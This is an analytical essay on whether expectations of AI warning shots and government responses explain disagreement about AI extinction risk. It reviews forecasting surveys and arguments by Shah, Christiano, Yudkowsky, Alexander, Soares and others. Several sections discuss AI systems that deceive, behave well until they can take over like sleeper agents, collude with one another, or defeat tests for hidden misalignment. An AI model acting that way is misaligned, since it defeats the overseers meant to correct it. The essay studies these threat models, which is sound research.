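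| Event and deadline | Experts: chance | Experts: factor | Super-forecasters: chance | Super-forecasters: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment, 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 16% | 13.4 |
| Deceptive AI, 2030 | 66% | 1.1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Power-seeking AI, 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 38% | 2.4 |
| A million deaths and an ineffectual response, 2050 | not asked | not asked | 6% | 23 |
| Failing institutions, 2050 | 43% | 0.9 | 31% | 1.0 |
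| High investment, hard alignment and little political attention, 2070 | 19% | 4.2 | 38% | 1.3 |
| No aligned general AI, 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 34% | 0.8 |

The factors are hard to compare across the two groups because a probability can't exceed 100%. An estimate of 17% can increase by a factor of about six at most, while an estimate of 0.25% can increase by a factor of up to 400.

The first three rows list the warning shots that both groups forecast. The experts gave all three a higher probability, which appears to contradict the proposed explanation. But forecasts of incidents by a given date also depend on how soon people expect powerful AI, so they don't show which group is more confident that a dangerous AI would reveal itself in time.

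The experts would learn little from the deceptive AI event because most of them already expected it. The event could be an incident in which an AI system did at least $10,000 of damage while concealing its plans, or simply a public report by a leading laboratory that one of its best systems had behaved deceptively.

The power-seeking event counts only if developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it does something like hoarding resources, manipulating people or copying itself. If this happened by 2050, the experts' average would rise to about 24%; otherwise it would fall to about 10%. So these experts would mostly find a long period without such an event reassuring. People who were sure that the most dangerous systems would hide their intentions should find it much less reassuring.

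### Questions about the response

Several interviewees described a warning and a response together, but the finished questions often kept only one of the two. One expert imagined an AI disaster that leads the United States, China, Israel and others to coordinate very closely on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The resulting question was only whether, by 2050, an intergovernmental body on AI standards exists with a budget of at least $20 million, American and Chinese membership, and leaders who understand existential risk. Another expert worried about AI systems wrecking democratic institutions while people respond inadequately or don't seem to care. The question based on this worry covers highly capable AI and declining institutions but omits the response. The question writers needed events they could check later, and an adequate response is difficult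 to define. But leaving out either the warning or the response makes it harder to learn how much people's estimates depend on what happens after a warning.

One question did include both the disaster and the response to it. The institute asked whether, by 2050, AI systems will cause more than a million deaths that no human intended and a panel of experts will then conclude that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The superforecasters found this the most informative question they answered, although one person with a strong opinion again had a large effect on the average. The institute did not ask them about a million deaths followed by an effective response, so we can't tell whether the deaths or the failed response would worry them more.

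In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of events. Their average estimate of extinction had by then risen to 0.94%, partly because one of them had moved from 1% to 4.2%. They gave a 2.8% chance that the million deaths and ineffectual response would occur and that experts would also think extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap to make. If all of that happened, their average would rise to 6.2%, which is about a third of the way to the experts' 16.8% in percentage points and about two thirds on a logarithmic scale. If administrative disempowerment and the power-seeking event happened as well, their average would reach about 10%.

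This is fairly favorable to the proposed explanation. Low estimators who learned that a terrible warning had occurred without an effective response would move much closer to the high estimators' current estimates. However, they would also have learned that AI can kill a million people by accident, which many of them had probably doubted. The experts' estimates might rise too, in which case the gap would close by less.

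Answers to other questions suggest that general trust in institutions has little to do with the gap. The "failing institutions" event covers a dramatic fall in charitable giving in the United States, a dramatic rise in corruption in the United States or Europe, or a dramatic rise in autocracy worldwide. Neither group's estimate would change much if it happened. The superforecasters also found a question about restrictions on computing power almost useless for predicting extinction. Forecasters could still be relying on governments to act after a frightening AI failure, since people can trust a government to handle an emergency without thinking well of it.

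The question that combines high investment, hard alignment and insufficient political attention to AI safety produced the experts' largest average factor, 4.2. The factor doesn't show how much the political part contributes, and alignment probably contributes a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues express a question's value of information as the percentage of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove. For the experts, learning whether an aligned general AI exists by 2070 would remove 14.7%, compared with 3% for the power-seeking event and 1.3% for administrative disempowerment. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named alignment problems among the best warning signs, and 10 named concrete harm.

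For the superforecasters, the question about aligned AI would remove only 0.4%, and the absence of such an AI would slightly lower their estimates. The paper suggests that they took this absence as a sign that no general AI of any kind had arrived. The samples were too small for any differences between questions within a group to be statistically significant.

### Incidents and restrictions in the 2026 expert panel

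The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, which answered questions between May 19 and June 10, also forecast smaller AI disasters. The institute asked panelists for the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public.

Here the superforecasters expected slightly more visible harm than the experts, although their median estimate of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was only about half as high. The proposed explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. Under the very generous assumption that every such event would be a usable warning and would lead to an adequate response, the chance that correction fails would be 38% on the experts' forecasts and 30% on the superforecasters'.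 On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about a third of the gap between the two groups' medians for catastrophe. It would account for less if both groups had the same realistic doubts about the response.

The panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave the same median, a 50% chance by 2030, so this expectation does little to distinguish the groups, though it may still affect individuals' estimates. Two people could also agree on when a restriction would come but disagree about whether it would help.

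Both groups seem to expect a government to step in before a major disaster. They thought that the harmful event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a one in three chance of such an event by then, compared with an even chance of a restriction by 2030. The panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers that the European Union's AI Act would bring into effect in August 2026. They were therefore expecting governments to act without a warning shot, based on evidence of dangerous capabilities and existing law. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, or that governments would regulate the use of AI systems rather than their release.

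The question defines a restriction narrowly. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

Some panelists wrote that warning events would trigger protective mandates before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which is almost exactly the reasoning the proposed explanation attributes to people with low estimates. But the institute's published findings compare group medians, so they don't show whether people who expected such mandates or early restrictions gave lower estimates of catastrophe than everyone else.

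### Surveys of AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% answered.

The participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found two clusters of belief. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstate catastrophic risks, and wanted general AI sooner. In the other, people saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The disagreement was only partial, since 77% of participants thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic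 risks.

None of the nine statements is about warning shots or government action. The closest is "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% accepted. Safety researchers gave it an average score of 1.3 and academics 2.9, where 1 means strong disagreement. Respondents who agreed with it tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Anyone who relies on an off switch must expect to notice bad behavior and to be able to stop it in time, which are small-scale versions of expecting warning shots and an institutional response. But the statement is about whether operators can control a machine. Someone could reject it and still expect governments to stop dangerous machines from being built, or accept it and doubt that a company would switch off a profitable system.

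Field drew his statements from 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections, and turned the nine most prominent into statements. If skeptical experts had mainly been counting on warnings and regulation, one would expect that objection to be among the nine, but it is not. This is only weak evidence against the proposed explanation, because people who have just heard an argument about how AI behaves will probably reply to that argument, and may not mention governments unless asked.

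In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts assess 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm, and they assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. These answers don't show whether the experts expect those groups to act, since people often assign responsibility to institutions that they expect to neglect it. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that catastrophic misuse would remain possible even with safety measures in place.

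Neither Field's results nor the panel's published findings statistically relate people's expectations about warning shots or government responses to their individual estimates of catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* does connect such events to each person's estimate, but it had very few participants, and its questions mix several beliefs.

### Timelines and alignment as confounders

Even a strong correlation in a large survey would be hard to interpret, because other beliefs tend to go with these two expectations. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees directly when they expected advanced AI, but noticed that those who saw more risk generally seemed to expect it sooner. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and whether respondents agreed was closely related to their other beliefs.

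An invented survey of 200 people shows how this could mislead. Half of them expect powerful AI soon and put the risk at 15%. The other half expect it much later and put the risk at 1%. The second half think governments would have decades to prepare, so 80 of them expect an adequate response, compared with 30 of the first half. Even if this expectation has no effect on anyone's estimate, the people who expect an adequate response will average 4.8%, and those who don't will average 11.9%. If the survey didn't ask about timelines, trust in institutions would appear to have a large effect on risk estimates.

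Adjusting for timelines would solve the problem in this example, but it could hide a real effect in other cases. Some people may expect powerful AI to arrive late because they think governments will slow it down. Comparing only people with the same timelines would then remove part of the influence of institutions.

The 2026 panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress also combine several beliefs. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Rapid progress therefore means both more dangerous AI and less time to respond to it, and the fivefold difference doesn't show how much each contributes.

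Beliefs about alignment could bias a correlation in either direction. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard will expect more incidents, which could make it look as if people with high catastrophe estimates believe in warning shots, as in the *Conditional Trees* forecasts. The same person may also doubt that any response would be adequate, because a government can order a company to fix its AI even if nobody knows how. In a survey, this doubt about the technology would look like distrust of government.

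McCaslin and colleagues point out that everyone in their study was either a concerned expert or a skeptical superforecaster, so forecasting skill or professional training could explain any difference between the two groups.

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems because they compare each person's own estimates under different assumptions. But a forecaster who imagines that AI has killed a million people will probably also revise her views on how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it is to align. Many of the superforecasters also struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that were consistent with their overall estimates. A more useful question would hold the other beliefs fixed: if a company builds an AI with dangerous goals in 2035, how likely is a catastrophe if a smaller failure happened in 2033, and how likely is it if nothing had visibly gone wrong?

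## Published arguments of individual estimators

Some people have published both an estimate and their reasons for it, and a few have also said how much the estimate would change if one of their assumptions were wrong. These statements are better evidence of what an estimate depends on than most survey answers are. But most people who have written at length about warnings give estimates of 10% or more, so their disputes are mostly about why estimates differ between 10% and 90%, and bear only indirectly on why others are as low as 0.1%.

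### Rohin Shah's case that researchers will fix what they see

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave his estimate in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort by those who worry about the long-term future. The remaining 10% makes him a high estimator by the cut-offs used here, although he counted as an optimist among alignment researchers. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called his 90% unusually large and attributed it mainly to his beliefs that AI will develop fairly gradually and that researchers will correct safety problems as they come up.

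Shah argued that if AI improves gradually, some systems will fail without causing extinction before any system fails in a way that does. He expected researchers to notice these failures and look for the cause instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again, though he thought several colleagues would disagree that they would look for the cause. His evidence was research on fairness, which grew quickly once people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Developers kept the unfair systems in use meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports him only partly, because the visible fault attracted researchers but did not stop firms from using the systems while the research continued.

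Shah also thought that an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, since they would switch it off if they saw what it was doing. He allowed for one exception, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems and lose control without being lied to. He would be very surprised if deception led to extinction without anyone having caught an AI deceiving people in an earlier, milder case. His interviewers asked whether researchers might mistake an early deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah found it strange to suppose that nobody would investigate why a system had withheld information, but admitted he had no particular argument against the possibility.

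He said he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, if the best AI went from below human level to far above any human within a week, though he trusted this figure even less than his others. His overall estimate was 10%, so his estimate for gradual development was at most a seventh of his estimate for a sudden jump. The two figures also imply that he gave a sudden jump no more than a one-in-seven chance, because anything higher would by itself have pushed the total above 10%. If he gave it one in ten, his estimate for gradual development would be only 3.3%, a 21-fold reduction.

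Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apparently puts the risk above 90%. If Shah came to expect a sudden jump, his estimate would rise from 10% to 70%, which covers 60 of the 80 percentage points between 10% and 90%, or 89% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This strongly supports the proposed explanation, at least for these two people. However, a sudden jump would mean more dangerous AI as well as less chance to react, as in the 2026 panel's scenario of rapid progress, and Shah's 70% doesn't separate these effects.

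Shah's more recent statements emphasize a different reason for optimism. He now leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast, he first said that he had found no compelling argument that AI systems will develop catastrophic goals by default. Developers reward systems for tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he would expect a badly trained system to grab whatever reward it can in that time. A plan to take over the world needs a much longer horizon. In the earlier formula, this supports a low D, the chance that anyone builds an AI that would be catastrophic if uncorrected. He then cited his expectation that people will see many of the problems in advance.

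Shah gave little weight to the good behavior of today's models, since they are not yet capable enough to raise the problems that first worried him. He also gave little weight to most reported cases of AI systems scheming. When he looked into the details, many seemed to him more like a system playing an incompetent villain from a science fiction novel than a competent system with dangerous ambitions. If an experienced safety researcher can reasonably find most reported incidents unlike the real danger, officials with less knowledge and time may dismiss a better warning too.

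According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. Wiblin's summary doesn't include a percentage, and Shah's 10% estimate from 2019 may not be his current one.

### Learning before the first critical try

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to this kind of optimism, made in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that alignment has to work the first time people run a system that could kill them all if it were misaligned. He argues that a failure on this "first critical try" would leave nobody to learn from it.

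Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked, as scientists usually can. He draws a comparison with neural networks, where most researchers used a mathematical function called the sigmoid for decades before a simpler alternative, the ReLU, became popular. In his view, a textbook from the future would presumably contain equally simple solutions for alignment, but people will have to make the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids.

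Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there will be a critical try but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Christiano argues that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study. They also have standards for understanding the inner workings of AI systems, which they can't yet meet but can use to measure progress.

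Christiano also doubts that AI systems will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to strike. If developers keep training systems to do impressive things, training will weed out any system that holds back. A system able to design dangerous nanotechnology will therefore have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument that people will have warning of a system's abilities, but not that they will have warning of its aims, because a system could do its best at every task and still conceal what it would do with more power.

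In response to the problem of concealed aims, Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance, including a system's tendency to act aligned because people are watching. In his view, solving that problem would make the others visible so that researchers could work on them too, but if they fail to solve it, they will miss the others and probably die. Much of the value of early failures therefore depends on people understanding deception before it becomes dangerous.

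Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about much of the rest. He thinks there may never be a "fire alarm", an event that makes everyone accept the danger, and that AI systems could take power in an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He also thinks firms can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. In his view, this lack of pressure makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

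Christiano expects plenty of evidence for people who look for it, but he is much less confident that events will make other people notice it. The phrase "expects warning shots" easily obscures this distinction, because specialists can learn a great deal from an experiment that alarms no one else.

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, which charts the figures Christiano gave in 2023, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Systems that humans build account for 15 percentage points of that, and later systems account for the other 7.

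### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Early failures help only if their lessons still apply to the systems that could end humanity. Christiano thinks those lessons largely could, because no foreseeable way of building AI requires a leap from low to high intelligence, and developers can keep training and correcting a system as its abilities grow.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies the same argument to recent models. Developers only needed methods that would carry over from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then from GPT-5.4 to the next model. They never needed the methods they used on GPT-3 to work on the far more capable GPT-5.4. The post adds that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky predicted had not happened, even though AI companies were already using AI heavily in their own research.

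Commenters raised several objections. One compared a misaligned AI to a clever thief. A homeowner can build a wall or leave out a chest of fake gold with a tracking device in it, and each trick may work for a while. But the thief learns from each one, and an AI developer keeps making the thief more intelligent. The same commenter was not surprised that no jump had happened yet, since AI research still depended on humans to direct and check the work.

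Another commenter argued that Anthropic's tests for hidden misalignment rely substantially on the models being too weak to cover it up, and that this assumption was becoming less safe as the models improved. If so, small steps between models are less reassuring, because a developer who corrects each model before building the next needs to see its faults. If a model can conceal a fault, its successors may inherit it, however small the steps. Whether lessons carry over from one model to the next would then depend mainly on whether people's ability to detect concealment grows as fast as AI systems' ability to conceal.

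In June 2026, Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours interviewed Geoffrey, a researcher whose new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing neglected approaches to AI safety. Geoffrey expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling such systems could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Systems that wait until nobody can stop them

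The blogger Scott Alexander put the risk of human extinction at around 33% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The essay presents the optimistic argument and then the argument that undermines it.

Between today's AI and one that could invent a weapon to kill everyone, he expects many intermediate systems, some as intelligent as the greatest human scientists. People would be able to get useful work out of them, and he describes four ways in which that could prevent disaster:

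- Millions of such systems might solve alignment.
- People might learn from each generation's failures how to make the next one safe enough.
- The failures might frighten everyone into slowing down.
- Friendly systems might close off the routes to mass killing before a hostile one could use them, for example by preparing vaccines against a dangerous virus.

Only the second and third of these depend on visible failures, and only the third requires governments or firms to slow down in response. Alexander's optimism therefore depends less on warning shots than Shah's did in 2019, and more on help from AI systems.

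All four could fail for the same reason. Alexander imagines an AI whose developers trained it to make cake, but which wants to make an odd crystal of sugar and fat. If it is intelligent enough, it knows that people would retrain it or switch it off for making crystals, so it makes excellent cake and waits. He compares it to a competent Soviet sympathizer in the United States, who behaves like a patriot for years, joins the CIA and waits for information worth passing on, rather than making speeches in the town square as a foolish one would.

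If the intermediate systems are sleeper agents of this kind, they will offer a convincing but false solution to alignment. People will find and fix the faults that make a system clumsy, but not those that make it good at deception. The systems will avoid frightening public failures because such failures would not serve their goals. The AI systems that are supposed to defend humanity will be working against it. This is a concrete case of the shared failure problem from the earlier arithmetic, because humanity loses both the warnings and the AI systems meant to help.

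Alexander thinks humanity will more likely than not survive, partly because he expects AI systems to become single-minded only gradually. He argues that humans are poor sleeper agents because they get bored, make friends and let things slip, and that an AI with loosely organized goals might be a poor one too. He expects people to die if AI switches to pursuing one goal consistently at about the level of a very bright human, and to muddle through if that happens only at a level far beyond any human. In the second case, many AIs would hide their intentions badly before one did it well.

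Alexander gives another reason to expect leaks. Two misaligned systems may want different things, and one might get a better deal from humans than from the other. The cake-making AI could offer to show people exactly what went wrong with its motives in return for a million dollars to spend on crystals. Alexander also notes that a revolt by millions of systems would require a lot of communication, which people could notice. Yudkowsky replies that very advanced systems may be able to make binding agreements without communicating. Alexander accepts that this would be a very bad sign, but he expects AI that can do good alignment research to come first.

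The argument that a system will wait holds only if the system has a hidden aim, cares about results far beyond its current task, knows that revealing its aim would work against it, and judges correctly when it is strong enough to succeed. Earlier systems with similar aims must also have been patient enough not to reveal them. Shah's point about short training tasks is an objection to the condition that the system cares about distant results, and Alexander's point about bad spies is an objection to the condition that earlier systems were patient. Neither objection rules the argument out. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a system might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods must hold up against that strategy.

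### Gradual progress may still be fast

Shah stressed in 2019 that by a "slow" takeoff he meant a gradual one, which could still happen in a short time. Researchers might learn from small steps even if they came quickly, especially with AI systems helping them. But a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would benefit little from six small steps in one year.

Shah himself made a similar distinction in 2025, telling Wiblin that progress would stay smooth relative to the computing power and labor that go into it, but that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors, would make it very fast in calendar time. He expects the process to take years rather than months. He also expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, because the two are so similar. Governance takes different skills, and he suspects people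 in governance will be less willing to hand work over to AI. He considers this problem so important that speeding up governance is one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

Christiano seems to have become less confident that takeoff will be slow, which he defines as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that he now gives this only a 40% chance. The report is secondhand and doesn't include a new risk estimate, so Christiano's 22% is best read as his view in 2023.

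Given these changes, someone could still share Shah's original confidence that failures will be visible but lose confidence in the response to them. Even a company may be slow to fix its own model. Shah explains that a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset others. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem. In practice, he says, a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

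### Nate Soares on warnings that governments ignore

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued in 2022 that *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. His argument allows that warning shots will come. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks after COVID-19, as practice for AI. He reasoned that if governments wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous even after a pandemic, they would not coordinate on AI.

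He considered the pandemic problem far easier. Only a few publicly funded researchers wanted to continue the virus work, whereas enormous economic forces favor rushing ahead with AI, and the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by his account, efforts to change biological policy had achieved almost nothing. Anyone who expects governments to behave more sensibly after an AI disaster therefore has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

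Soares considered two answers. The first is that AI may need only small and imprecise government action, a view he said he did not really understand. The second is that advisers gain influence as they grow older and more senior. He had some sympathy with this but doubted that good advisers have much effect.

Commenters criticized the inference from one failure to a general rule. One listed cases of strong government action, including the response to the September 11 attacks and the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, and suggested that the response depends on features such as whether the harm is sudden, whether it could affect decision-makers personally, and whether a policy is ready. Someone defending Soares replied that AI is harder than any problem governments have handled well, so even their best past performance would not be enough.

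Another commenter challenges Soares's assumption that a government that fails at an easy task will also fail at a harder one. The commenter argues that governments are large and varied, and sometimes manage the harder task but fail at the easier one, yet still puts the hope of sane government behavior on AI at only about 10%, with a question mark. Someone could therefore accept this objection, the strongest to Soares's argument, and still give a high estimate of catastrophe.

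The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion, because Soares was describing one movement's attempt to influence one area of policy over less than two years. A British commenter had found policy surprisingly easy to influence in the same period. Another commenter, with experience of institutional reform, said that activists normally expect to spend six to ten years getting significant legislation passed. That is a fair defense of governments in general, but it is little comfort if the danger comes less than six years after the warning.

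One commenter suggested that a warning shot could lead the top AI companies to slow down or spend more on safety even without a change in the law. Another cited a prediction market that in 2022 gave a 7% chance that, by 2028, some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously. Because this probability covers both the event and the reaction, a low number could mean that traders expected no alarming event, or that they expected one but thought it wouldn't make researchers more concerned.

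*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes the failure of warning shots to what people believe before the event. It argues that several have already failed because even experts didn't agree on what was happening. The release of ChatGPT did work as a warning for the writer, because he or she had already spent years thinking about what such a system would imply about future AI, safety and regulation. If this is right, the same incident can be a usable warning for one person and a curiosity for another, so the number of incidents won't predict the response.

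### A treaty, a serious effort or ordinary adaptation

Yudkowsky and Soares combine their arguments in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are almost certain of catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, so they call for an international treaty to stop its development. In online answers that accompany the book, they allow that warning shots may come, but say that people will make good use of them only if they have prepared. Their argument therefore does not assume that institutions can never act. In the terms of the earlier formula, they put most of their hope in action without a warning and see very little chance of correction after someone has built the system.

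The philosopher Toby Ord is unusual in having estimated how much a human response would reduce existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six from any cause. He said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that year that the one in six already allows for people taking the risks more seriously, and that he would say one in three if humanity mostly went on ignoring them.

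The response he expects therefore halves his estimate for all causes together. He gave that comparison for the total, not for AI alone, but halving an AI estimate would close only 15% of a hundredfold gap between AI estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less worried. They decline to give a probability, having argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. A new method may spread through laboratories quickly, they argue, but organizations take decades to build products around it and change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That gives people time to find faults. They also expect that nobody will trust an AI with anything critical until it has proved reliable in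 less critical work.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from many kinds of failure, including ones nobody predicted. This includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defenses outside the AI itself, such as computer security. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. They expect firms, courts and regulators to make thousands of ordinary corrections, so they see no need for a dramatic warning shot or emergency treaty.

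A sleeper agent would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's probation because it would work reliably as long as its work was unimportant. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers should address during development and use, which is close to what Shah and Christiano hope. Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on slow adoption is a separate weakness, because the years hospitals and banks take to adopt the technology make little difference if the first dangerous system is already doing research inside the company that built it.

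### Who fits the pattern

The high estimators here doubt the response more consistently than they doubt that warnings will come. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal in advance, yet he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way" even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. Soares's argument works just as well if warning shots are common. If either of them became convinced that AI will fail visibly and often, his estimate would probably not fall by much.

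Alexander's view is mixed. If people caught a few sleeper agents, he is "not too optimistic" that they would suspect the rest. They might conclude only that one cake-making robot went wrong in one odd situation. But he became slightly more hopeful after seeing how much fairly mild misbehavior by Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people in early 2023, and he thinks the pandemic showed that people can switch very quickly from underreacting to overreacting. Such an erratic response could lead to a drastic halt to AI development or to no action at all.

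The proposed explanation also fails to fit some of the low or skeptical estimates. Ben Garfinkel's 0.4%, from the reviews of Carlsmith's work, rests mainly on his doubt that ordinary training would produce a system determined to take over. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, lists eight ways the case for doom could be wrong and gives each a probability that he admits he made up. Some of these involve neither a warning nor government action. For example, extra intelligence might bring rapidly diminishing returns (25%), so that a superhuman AI has no great advantage over people, or alignment might turn out to be trivial, so that it's enough to tell a language model to use common sense.

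Hanania calculates that ten such objections, each with a 20% chance of being right, would leave the pessimists only an 11% chance of being right. This assumes that the objections are independent. If they were either all right or all wrong, the pessimists' chance would be 80%. An optimist who relies on having many opportunities to correct course must also assume that they won't all fail together.

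The table lists the estimates and expectations of the people whose arguments appear above. The percentages all date from 2023 or earlier and refer to different outcomes.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Expected warning | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10%, existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 2020 | Not central to his estimate | Serious enough to halve total existential risk |
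| Shah | 10%, extinction, without extra effort | 2019 | Very likely if progress is gradual | Researchers fix causes, not just symptoms |
| Shah | "Unlikely", no percentage | 2025 | Many problems visible early, though a system might wait | Safety research keeps pace, governance may not |
| Christiano | 22%, AI takeover | 2023 | Much to learn from experiments, perhaps no public alarm | Quite possibly unproductive |
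| Alexander | 33%, extinction | 2023 | Likely, unless systems are good at hiding their aims | Erratic |
| Soares | Above 77%, existential catastrophe | 2021 | Possible, but makes little difference | Very poor |
| Yudkowsky | Above 90%, extinction, by Alexander's account | 2023 | Too little to learn from before the first critical try | Inadequate unless it stops anyone from building the system |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decline to give one | 2025 | Many ordinary failures during slow adoption | Gradual adaptation and resilience |

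## How institutions have reacted to failures

Soares based his doubts about governments on their response to COVID-19, and a commenter countered with the response to September 11 and the Y2K computer repairs. Either side could add more examples. Research that compares many disasters is more useful because it can examine why some changed policy and others didn't. The series of real AI failures since July 2026 can also be compared with that research.

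### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists call a shock that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland, who did much of the work on the idea, defined it in *After Disaster* (1997) as an event that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because many of them change nothing.

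He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. It could act quickly because it had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, so proposals were ready. An established community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group at the time, and Congress mostly sent relief money. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, well-organized supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite lessons from an accident that did little visible harm.

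In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland warned that a new rule after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it. Officials may pass a rule they already wanted, or one that merely looks like action.

If he is right, the response depends less on the size of the harm than on whether organized people have a proposal ready and whether everyone agrees about the cause. An adequate response after a warning and adequate action without one would then depend on much the same preparation, which complicates the earlier formula, since it treats them as separate quantities.

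### Nuclear weapons, climate, cars and viruses

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet leaders personally, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. It led to no treaty or public debate because hardly anyone heard of it until after the Cold War. Accidents at power plants are harder to hide. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. Germany reacted even more strongly to the Fukushima accident of 2011 and decided to close all its reactors, but this probably caused deaths because coal plants ran longer.

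Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Optimists can cite this record, though pessimists can reply that it took luck and that about 12,000 warheads remain.

Climate policy offers more support for the pessimists' view. Governments signed treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. Global warming doesn't meet most of Birkland's definition, because it is gradual, its harms are spread over the whole world, and people can always argue about what caused a particular flood. Even so, subsidies helped make solar power cheap, and the worst warming projections now look less likely. The response has been slow and partial, but that may be enough for a danger that develops over a century.

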